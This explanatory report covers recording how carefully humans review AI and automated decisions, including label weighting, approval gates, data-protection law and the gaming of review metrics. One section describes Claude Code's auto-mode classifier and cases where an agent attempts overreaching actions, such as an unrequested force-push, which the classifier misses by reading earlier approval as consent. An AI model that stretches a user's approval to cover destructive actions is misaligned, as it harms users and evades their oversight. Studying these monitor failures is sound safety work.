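In this example, correct weights help as much as 64% more labels would. But if the two halves had chances of 80% and 60%, correct weights would help only as much as about 2% more labels, and buying more labels would be a better use of the money. A scrutiny record is therefore useful mainly when attention varies widely. If the scores are unrelated to attention, using them as weights does as much harm as discarding almost 40% of the labels.

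The mixed-label model can also make a reward model overconfident if the developer discounts labels too heavily. In an earlier example, 90% of people preferred answer A, but random errors in 16.3% of labels reduced A's share to 77%. Those errors correspond to a 67% chance that each label was a real judgment. With that figure, the model correctly recovers the 90%. If the developer assumes 50% instead, the formula implies that 104% of people prefer A. Because a share can't exceed 100%, training would keep widening the margin between the answers.

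Small samples are a common cause of wrong weights. In MultiPref, most annotators with very low reliability scores had labeled only a few items. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* warns that the classic form of Dawid and Skene's method often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If the method estimates that a reviewer never rejects a sound item, a single rejection from that reviewer outweighs any number of approvals from reviewers who sometimes miss faults.

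A common remedy is to pull each estimate toward the group's average until there is enough evidence. Suppose the average catch rate is 50% and the company gives it the weight of ten planted errors. A reviewer who has missed their first two planted errors gets an estimate of 5/12, or 42%, instead of zero. If they go on to miss all of their first 40, the estimate falls to 10%.

Weights can also remove a group's views. Imagine 100 attentive labelers, 30 of whom know a subject well and answer quickly. Of these 30, 80% prefer answer A, compared with 40% of the others. Filtering out fast answers removes 18 of the 30 and 14 of the other 70.

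| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who know the subject | 30 of 100 | 12 of 68 |
| Share who prefer A | 52% | 47% |

The filter reverses the majority even though nobody was careless. Giving fast answers less weight has the same effect in a milder form. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) also warns that filtering out spammers distorts the distribution of labels.

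Comparing each labeler's times with their own usual pace would avoid much of this problem. Removing people only when they fail questions with clear answers would also help avoid it, provided those answers are equally clear to every group. Either way, a developer should compare the results with and without the weights, and keep the original labels so that somebody else can undo the choice.

### Minimum scrutiny by severity

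At a gate, the software checks whether an approval is strong enough for the action. Suppose 2% of actions are faulty before review, and the company will accept an average loss of one minute of repair time per action. The required catch rate then depends on how much repair time a missed fault causes.

| Repair time after a missed fault | Average loss without review | Catch rate needed | Possible rule |
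|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 seconds | None | Allow automatically |
| 2 hours | 2.4 minutes | 58% | One careful review |
| 20 hours | 24 minutes | 96% | Two independent careful reviews |
| 1,000 hours | 20 hours | 99.9% | Block the action or make it reversible first |

Two reviewers who each catch 80% of faults catch 96% between them if their errors are independent and either can stop the action. If each also rejects 5% of sound actions, together they stop almost 10% of them. For the most damaging actions, no realistic amount of review is enough, and taking a backup first may help more than adding a third reviewer.

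The gate can check for signs that predict a reviewer's catch rate, though it can't measure that rate for a single decision. If somebody approves a database deletion without opening the script that performs it, the gate can display the script and prompt the reviewer again, or send the request to a colleague.

Anthropic already sorts actions by severity in Claude Code's auto mode. Reading and searching files needs no approval. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later. Most other actions, including typed commands and changes outside the project, go to the classifier. The tiers depend on what an action could do, not on an estimate of how carefully a person would have reviewed it.

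### Choosing what to re-review

A company that has time to re-examine some old approvals would do better to rank them by the chance that the approved item is faulty, multiplied by the damage a fault would do, than simply to start with those that received the least scrutiny.

| Approval | Chance of a fault | Repair time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit, barely examined | 1.8% | 10 minutes | 11 seconds |
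| Risky database change, carefully examined | 2.2% | 20 hours | 26 minutes |
| Risky database change, barely examined | 9.1% | 20 hours | 109 minutes |

The chances assume that 2% of routine edits and 10% of risky changes are faulty before review, with the usual catch rates of 80% for careful review and 10% for minimal review. The barely examined risky change should be re-reviewed first, but the carefully examined one should still come well before the routine edit. The company should also consider how long each re-review takes.

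Re-review helps only if somebody can still act on the result. It can't restore a deleted database. Merged code, saved permission rules and training labels are better candidates, because they keep having effects until somebody changes them.

### When an approval should expire

An approval should stop counting when what the reviewer examined changes. If the record contains a digest of a script, the gate can compare it with the current file and require a new approval when they differ. A fixed time limit is a cruder test because the script can change before the limit expires. If a script has a 1% chance of changing each day, there is about a 60% chance it will change within 90 days. A time limit is still useful as a second safeguard, since a digest of the script doesn't cover the packages it installs or the online services it contacts.

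Expiry matters most for saved rules, because one decision can allow thousands of later actions. According to Anthropic, when a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code drops rules known to let an agent run almost any code, such as those that allow all typed commands or any Python script, because the classifier would never check the commands they cover. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. A company could likewise cancel broad rules and keep narrow ones after a major update to the agent, when experience with the old version no longer shows how often the new one makes mistakes.

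### Approvals mistaken for wider consent

An approval can also be valid and carefully given but apply to a different action. Anthropic examined overreaching actions that auto mode's classifier had failed to block. It found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger, for example that a command would delete something, but had wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

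In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether the consent covers everything the action could affect.

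More reasoning did not solve the problem. The classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage that reconsiders those flags.

| | Overreaching actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage removes nearly all false alarms but also lets through dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

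A better approval record might help, though nobody seems to have tested this. The classifier has to infer what the user agreed to from the user's messages and the agent's commands. A record could state, for example, that the user approved deleting one named branch (a separate line of work on the code) on their own computer, once. The gate could then require a new approval before the agent deleted a different branch, or the same branch on the server that colleagues share.

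The scrutiny fields would also help the gate decide whether to treat an earlier approval as a precedent. Someone who read a command and its target before approving has given some evidence of what they would accept next time. A reflexive click doesn't show that the person understood even the first action, so the gate shouldn't treat it as a precedent for a second.

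## What the law asks a record of human review to show

Under EU and UK data protection law, a decision can count as solely automated if a person approved it without really examining it, and the people affected by such a decision have extra rights. An employer, bank or insurer may therefore have to show what its reviewers did.

### "Solely automated" decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the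 decision.

Article 22 doesn't define how much human involvement takes a decision out of the "solely automated" category. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. They also advised organisations to record the degree of human involvement when they assess a system's risks. That assessment describes the process in general, so it doesn't show what happened in any one case.

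The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers for suspected fraud as solely automated, because the company hadn't shown that its employees' involvement was more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

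The Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber about €825 million after finding that it had automatically deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Uber has appealed. The regulator described these decisions as fully automated, so the fine doesn't show how it would treat a decision that a person had approved with a quick click.

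### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

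The consequences of failing the test have also changed. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, on 5 February 2026 the UK moved from a general ban on significant decisions made without a person, with some exceptions, to a more permissive system. An organisation can now make most of these decisions as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health data.

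A UK employer can therefore choose between real review and automation with safeguards. An employer that believes its managers are reviewing decisions when they are only clicking "approve" will probably have left out the safeguards the law requires.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, meaningful involvement requires a person who

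- reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome,
- is able to influence that outcome,
- has the discretion and authority to change the decision,
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and
- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. In the draft, the ICO also tells organisations that they "should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision".

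ICO guidance uses "should" for what the regulator expects and "must" for what the law requires. The draft doesn't prescribe fields for the record or a minimum review time. An employer can document a manager's authority and training once, but the manager may consider the relevant data for one candidate and not for the next.

The ICO had not published its final guidance by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Leiu (2026) expected in *Automated decision-making* that a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions would follow later in the year. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described its guidance on these subjects as "forthcoming". The ICO's rules for agents are at an earlier stage. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* that the ICO asked companies how logging could support lawful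 decisions made in several steps.

### Rubber-stamped job applications

Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment based on its work with more than 30 employers. Many used tools that score how well candidates fit a job. Most of the employers thought these tools only supported their managers' decisions. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

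In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone and can open each candidate's answers, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one.

A single hiring round can therefore include both kinds of decision. The successful candidate may have had a thorough human review while a rejected candidate had none. An average review time for the whole round would hide this difference, because the long reviews would mostly be of candidates who advanced.

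The ICO reports that it often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates, and that employers couldn't consistently show how they prevented this. It didn't measure how often managers skipped these candidates. Employers' own accounts are more favorable. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures are self-reported and cover AI use in general, so they don't contradict the ICO's findings.

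The regulator was concerned about rubber-stamping before the law changed. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the system's outputs. The second condition is important because, as with permission prompts, frequent agreement alone doesn't show carelessness.

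### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026).

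Three articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, bear on records of human review. Article 12 covers logging, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 26 covers the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system.

| Provision | Main requirement | Must the log name the reviewer? | Must it show depth of review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, all high-risk systems | The system can automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works | Not specified | No |
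| Article 12, remote biometric identification | The log also covers the time of each use, the database searched and the input that produced a match | Yes, everyone who verified the result | No |
| Article 14 | People can understand the system, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | No | No |
| Article 26 | Deployers assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months | No | No |

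The Act explicitly requires logs to identify reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera feed against a database. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though police, migration, border and asylum authorities may be exempt. The log must identify these people but need not record what they compared, so it would contain every required entry even if both confirmed the match without looking at the face.

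An employer could assign a trained manager to oversee a recruitment tool and keep the system's logs without recording which manager confirmed which rejection. Article 14 names automation bias as a risk but addresses it through the system's design and the reviewer's awareness. An employer that wants evidence of whether its managers over-rely on the tool will have to collect more than the Act requires.

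### California's definition of human involvement

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but California's privacy regulations define human involvement. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. A business avoids these rules if a human reviewer

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
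- reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. Exceptions to the opt-out include some hiring tools. California approved the regulations in September 2025 and gave businesses already using such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply.

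California's conditions resemble the ICO's criteria but are already part of a binding regulation. The definition requires actual analysis, so a manager who has full authority but reads only the score doesn't meet it. The definition doesn't require businesses to record the reviewer's name or how thorough the review was.

### Two hundred rejections in ten minutes

Suppose an AI tool recommends rejecting 200 job applicants, and a recruiter confirms all of them between 10:00 and 10:10. The log contains the recruiter's name and the time of each confirmation.

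The recruiter averaged three seconds per applicant. If reading an application properly takes at least a minute, the recruiter could have read at most ten of the 200 in those ten minutes. But they might have spent five hours reading all 200 the day before and then entered the decisions together. The log would look the same in both cases, because it records when the recruiter clicked but not when they opened the applications.

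The recruiter overturned nothing, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool is wrong. If 5% of its rejections were mistakes, a recruiter who caught 80% of mistakes would have only about a 0.03% chance of finding none among 200 rejections. If 0.1% were mistakes, the same recruiter would have about an 85% chance of finding none.

The table shows how far the log would help the employer under each set of rules. The AI Act row covers a case in which the Act's high-risk rules already apply.

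| Rules | What the employer needs to show | What names and times prove | What a scrutiny field could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decisions weren't based solely on automated processing | Someone confirmed them, at a speed that suggests a token gesture | Which applications the recruiter opened, including on earlier days |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Meaningful involvement in each decision | The same, with no evidence that any particular applicant got a review | Which applicants got a review and which need the safeguards |
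| AI Act | A competent person had oversight, and the employer kept the required logs | Who acted, but not their training or authority | Signs that the recruiter was over-relying on the tool |
| California | The reviewer analyzed the output and other relevant information | Nothing about what the recruiter read or understood | Whether the recruiter saw the application or only the score |

Suppose a fuller record shows that the recruiter opened eight applications for about a minute each and confirmed the other 192 rejections from a list of scores. On the ICO's reading, those 192 rejections were solely automated. In the UK, the employer could keep them but would have to give the applicants the safeguards. In the EU, it would also need one of Article 22's exceptions for the rejections to be lawful. For the other eight, the record is consistent with a real review but doesn't prove one.

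Recording scrutiny could therefore hurt an employer that has been claiming human review for all 200 applicants, but it would help one whose recruiter did the five hours of reading, since the ordinary log makes that recruiter look careless.

None of these rules requires an employer to measure what share of the AI's mistakes its recruiter catches. A recruiter could have the right training and authority, read every application and still confirm most of the AI's mistakes because its score swayed them. The decisions might then qualify as having meaningful human involvement even though the review gave applicants little protection. Planted errors would reveal this problem, but they wouldn't replace review of each applicant, for the same reason that the ICO rejects spot checks.

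### Reconstructing one decision on demand

An employer may not discover what its records lack until an applicant complains. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations practise beforehand with a "proof drill", in which staff pick one recent case that AI influenced and try to assemble a file that an outsider could follow from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour limit as a starting point for some kinds of work, adjusted according to risk.

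The file would contain four kinds of record, shown here for one of the 200 applicants.

| Record | Contents for this applicant |
|---|---|
| What happened | The application, the score, the recruiter's confirmation and any edits, all with times |
| The system in force | The version of the tool, its instructions and settings on that day, and who approved important changes |
| What the outcome relied on | The main inputs that shaped the score and where they came from |
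| Accountability and learning | Who was responsible, which checks took place, monitoring results for the period and any later changes |

If staff can't produce the file, Bouzoukas would treat this as a gap to fix and retest, without assuming anyone was at fault. The drill takes little work because it covers only one case, but it can easily miss a gap that affects only some cases. If 10% of decisions lack an essential record, twelve monthly drills on randomly chosen cases have a 28% chance of finding nothing. An organisation that lets its staff choose the case will learn even less.

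An employer can also pass the drill if its reviewers only rubber-stamp decisions. The file could contain the correct application, score, tool version and recruiter's name for a decision that took three seconds. Evidence of scrutiny would naturally go in the entry for "which checks took place", but a policy requiring managers to read every application doesn't show that this manager read this one.

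Some of that evidence is lost unless the software records it immediately. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Phiri (2026) asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a doctor saw when overriding an AI recommendation. In a reply, Royce Priem argues that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what was on the screen or whether the doctor could still intervene. Similarly, in the recruiter's case, the employer can look up the tool's version later, but if the software never recorded whether it displayed the full application or only a red score, a drill can only reveal that this information is missing.

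## How reviewers respond when their scrutiny is recorded

Reviewers usually find out that software is recording how they work. If managers judge them by a measure such as dwell time, reviewers benefit from improving the number, and careful review is rarely the easiest way to do that.

### How people could game each measure

| Measure | Cheap way to improve it | What would expose this | Cost of the second measure |
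|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Leave the item open while doing something else | Whether long reviews still catch more planted errors than short ones | Enough planted errors to compare the two |
| Comments | Write "Looks good, thanks" | A colleague checks whether a sample of comments led to changes | A few minutes per comment |
| Approval rate | Reject a few sound items | Re-review of rejected items | A second full review of each |
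| Declared depth | Choose "read in full" every time | The log of files opened | False accusations against people who read the file in another program |
| Catch rate | Learn to recognize planted errors, or warn colleagues about them | Re-review of ordinary approvals | Many re-reviews, because real faults are rare |

Suppose reviews longer than a minute catch 70% of planted errors and shorter ones catch 20%. If reviewers start leaving items open after they finish, until half of the recorded long reviews are really short ones, the catch rate for long reviews falls to 45%. The company can see from this drop that dwell time has become a much less reliable sign of scrutiny, without working out who padded their times.

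Exposing token rejections also takes fairly little time. If 2% of items are faulty and a reviewer rejects items at random, about 2% of the rejected items will be faulty. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of faults and rejects 5% of sound items, about a quarter of the rejected items will be faulty. A colleague who re-examines 20 rejections has a 67% chance of finding no faults if the rejections were random, but a 0.4% chance if the reviewer was careful. Re-examining 20 items at ten minutes each takes a little over three hours.

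### A time target in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy offers some evidence of what happens when dwell time becomes a target. Doctors who inspect the bowel for longer tend to find more polyps, so one institution asked all 42 of its endoscopists to inspect for at least seven minutes. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) covered 23,910 examinations and reported that the share of examinations meeting the target rose from 65% to almost 100%. The number of polyps found per examination started at 0.48 and didn't increase.

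The doctors may not have cheated. Some may have withdrawn the scope more slowly without looking more carefully, and about two thirds of examinations already met the target at the start, which left limited room for improvement. But once nearly all the doctors met the target, meeting it no longer distinguished one from another.

More time can help when it changes the examination itself. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* reports a randomized trial in which doctors used a timer to pace their withdrawal of the colonoscope over either six or nine minutes. They found adenomas in 27.1% of patients in the six-minute group and 36.6% in the nine-minute group. The difference was larger for less experienced doctors, at 23.5% and 36.8%.

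Another hospital only began recording withdrawal time. *Effect of simply recording colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2010) compared the five months before and after, and found that the share of examinations detecting polyps rose from 37.7% to 41.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors there averaged 11 minutes on screening examinations that found nothing, well above the recommended six, so they may have had little reason to slow down.

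If a software company disabled the "approve" button for 30 seconds, every reviewer would wait, but they might not examine the command any more closely. The company might do better to use that time to walk the reviewer through the script that the command will run.

### What monitoring does to workers

Employers often justify electronic monitoring by saying it improves performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 samples of workers and experimental participants. The table shows the correlation between monitoring and four outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

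| Outcome | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These are small effects. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. Researchers found no relationship between monitoring and performance, whether they measured the quality or the quantity of work.

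However, the averages combine systems that gave workers feedback, where monitoring's correlation with stress was 0.27, with systems that didn't, where it was −0.02. This is a concern for planted errors, which are supposed to improve detection partly through feedback. Job satisfaction also fell more when monitoring came with performance targets (−0.25, compared with −0.08 without them), though that difference is less certain.

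Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the field research took place in call centers, so the results may not carry over to people who review code. Some newer evidence is more favorable. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) found that monitoring was positively related to performance among 223 employees in China. But this single correlational study does little to change Siegel and colleagues' performance estimate, which draws on 32 samples and about 9,500 people.

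Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose wasn't associated with any gain in performance.

There is less evidence on trust. Siegel and colleagues didn't analyze it, partly because fewer studies had measured it. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers in three waves and found that trust, privacy concerns and perceived fairness affected whether they complied with surveillance. This kind of survey can't show how much trust an employer loses by starting to monitor people.

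Telling people they are accountable doesn't necessarily make them check more. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes misled them. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

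So a company shouldn't expect a scrutiny field to make its reviewers more careful. The field's value has to come from how the company uses the information.

### Timing data annotators

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which annotators checked labels suggested by an AI system. Those who spent more time on the whole task were more accurate and missed fewer of the AI's errors, though they also changed more labels that were already right. The time spent on a single label was almost no guide to its accuracy, since correct and incorrect annotations both took 55 seconds on average. An employer who rejected individual labels for being done quickly would therefore be relying on the less informative measure.

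Annotators also sped up, from 71 seconds on each of the first three items to 48 seconds on each of the rest. Some of the speedup probably came from learning the task. Flat per-item pay also means that working faster raises hourly earnings. At 20 cents per item, someone who takes 48 seconds earns $15 an hour, and someone who takes 71 seconds earns about $10.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation practice, warns that strict limits on viewing time reduce performance and satisfaction. It recommends using observed completion times to set fair hourly rates, and paying more for complex items. Careful annotators might welcome this use of time tracking.

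Workers don't always expect such uses. Elon Musk's xAI told the tutors who help train its AI to install Hubstaff, which tracks keystrokes and mouse movements and takes screenshots. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company’s Employees Under Surveillance*, the company said the software would streamline work and give "clearer insights into daily tutoring activities". One employee called it "surveillance disguised as productivity". This is one person's reaction, and it doesn't establish whether the tutors' labels got better or worse.

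### Cigna's four minutes

Cigna's ordinary reviews, as opposed to its batch denials through PxDx, show how an employer can use time data to discourage scrutiny. Debby Day worked there as a medical director for more than 15 years, deciding cases that nurses had recommended for denial or were unsure about. Rucker and Armstrong based their 2024 article on Day's account, interviews with two other former medical directors, internal emails, a recorded call and the company's dashboards for January and February 2022.

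Cigna shared the dashboard with more than 70 doctors, who could compare their output with that of their peers. It listed a "handle time" for each kind of case, which was four minutes for a prior authorization (a request to approve treatment in advance). It also gave each doctor a percentage score. The reporters could reproduce 87% of the scores with a simple formula:

score = (cases handled × handle time) / hours worked

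A doctor who decides 15 prior authorizations an hour scores 100%, so one who spends six minutes on each, and decides ten an hour, scores 67%. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. If the same formula applied then, she had to average less than six minutes per case.

Day said managers treated the handle time as a maximum and discussed only how long she took, not whether her decisions were right. She also said some colleagues kept pace by pasting in the nurse's wording for a denial, a habit known as "click and close". Another former medical director described the same practice. In a 2019 email, Day's boss wrote that transaction volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

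Cigna disputed much of this. It said the handle time was an average, the dashboard mainly helped it employ enough doctors, and neither denials nor handle time affected pay. It called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it had never heard of "click and close" and wouldn't tolerate it. It said denials take longer than approvals, so pressure to work fast wouldn't encourage them. It also said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but didn't explain how. Cigna acknowledged that managers might use the score to discuss a doctor who was "a significant outlier", and said it was reassessing the dashboard because of the confusion it had caused.

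Even if the four minutes were only an average, they would make a poor target. If half the doctors take three minutes and half take five, the average is four. When the slower half speeds up to four, the average falls to three and a half, and a manager who updates the target will push them to speed up again. There is no evidence that Cigna adjusted its times this way, but any employer that bases a target on current speed risks doing so.

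A manager worried about wrong denials could have used the same dashboard to check quality, looking first at the doctors who scored above 100% and having someone re-review a sample of their cases. Day and others asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, and by her account nobody would tell them. That rate would have been an imperfect check, since few patients appeal, but it would have added some measure of accuracy to the measure of speed.

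### Reasons not to know

Records of scrutiny can end up in court. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used Cigna's internal records to report an average review time of 1.2 seconds, and that figure later appeared in a federal judge's ruling. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that not measuring review times is safer.

Keeping no record of scrutiny protects a company only where the other side has to prove that the review was inadequate. Under European data protection law, the company may have to prove that a person was meaningfully involved, and a missing record weakens its case. A company is probably worst off if it records thousands of skimmed approvals and does nothing, because the log is then evidence that it knew about them.

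The effect of writing "skimmed" on a reviewer depends on what the company asked for and how much time it gave them. If the rules allowed a quick look at low-risk commands, the entry shows that the reviewer followed them and didn't claim to have done more. If the reviewer had 200 items to clear by noon, the entry is evidence that the company left no time for a closer look. But if the job required a full reading and there was time for one, writing "skimmed" comes close to admitting that they didn't do the job.

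Reviewers who expect to be punished for writing "skimmed" will stop writing it, and the company will lose the kind of declaration that is easiest to believe. The company can encourage reviewers to stay honest by having the skimmed item reviewed again instead of warning the person who skimmed it.

### Recording less about each person

Most uses of a scrutiny record don't require a manager to see a named person's times.

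| Use | Detail needed | Who needs the name |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a closer look at a gate | Signs from the current decision | Nobody beyond the usual approval log |
| Weighting training labels | Signs from each decision, with a code in place of the name | Nobody |
| Planning staff and workload | Totals per queue and week | Nobody |
| Retraining | One person's results on planted errors | The reviewer and a trainer |

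Totals protect individual reviewers only if the group is large enough. If a night queue has one reviewer, its weekly average is that person's average. Totals also hide a careless reviewer among careful ones, which is the main argument for keeping individual results on planted errors. An employer can respond to poor results with retraining, as airports do, and keep the results separate from pay.

The separation must extend to reporting lines, because if the trainer reports to the manager who sets bonuses, reviewers will assume that the manager sees everything. A company could give the data to a separate quality team and specify in advance the few cases in which that team may give the manager a reviewer's name, such as when the reviewer still misses nearly all planted errors after retraining.

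Deleting data early also protects reviewers, but it can prevent the company from recalculating its estimates of scrutiny later. Keystrokes and screenshots add little to those estimates, so the company could delete them within days, if it collects them at all. Dwell times and lists of opened files are worth keeping for as long as the approval still has effects. For training labels that could mean years, so the company should remove the link between each reviewer's code and name much sooner. It should also set the deletion schedule before any dispute, since deleting records after a complaint can look like destroying evidence.

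### When the workload is the problem

A reasonable objection is that a company with overworked reviewers should reduce their workload instead of documenting the consequences. Often a simple count is enough to show the problem. ProPublica cites court testimony that one medical director at the insurer Aetna could rule on 10,000 cases a year. In 2,000 working hours, that leaves at most 12 minutes per case. Some Cigna doctors decided more than 10,000 cases in a month. Such a workload clearly rules out proper review, even without a scrutiny field, and the money for building one would be better spent on hiring more doctors or reducing referrals.

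The record is useful when review counts look reasonable but scrutiny is uneven. A team that reviews 20 pull requests per person per day has an average of 24 minutes for each. If most of them arrive in the two hours before a late-afternoon release, reviewers may catch 70% of planted errors in the morning and only 30% in the late afternoon, while the daily count stays at 20. The record can also show whether a remedy worked. If the company hires another reviewer and the afternoon catch rate stays at 30%, lack of time probably wasn't the main obstacle, and the company should check what the review screen displays.

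Day's dispute with Cigna concerned this kind of information. She said she used her extra minutes to correct nurses' mistakes, such as a recommendation to deny a neck ultrasound for a patient with a hip injury. The dashboard recorded the minutes but not the corrections, so her care appeared only as low productivity. A column for corrected errors would have shown what she did with the time, although it would have made a difference only if her managers wanted to know.
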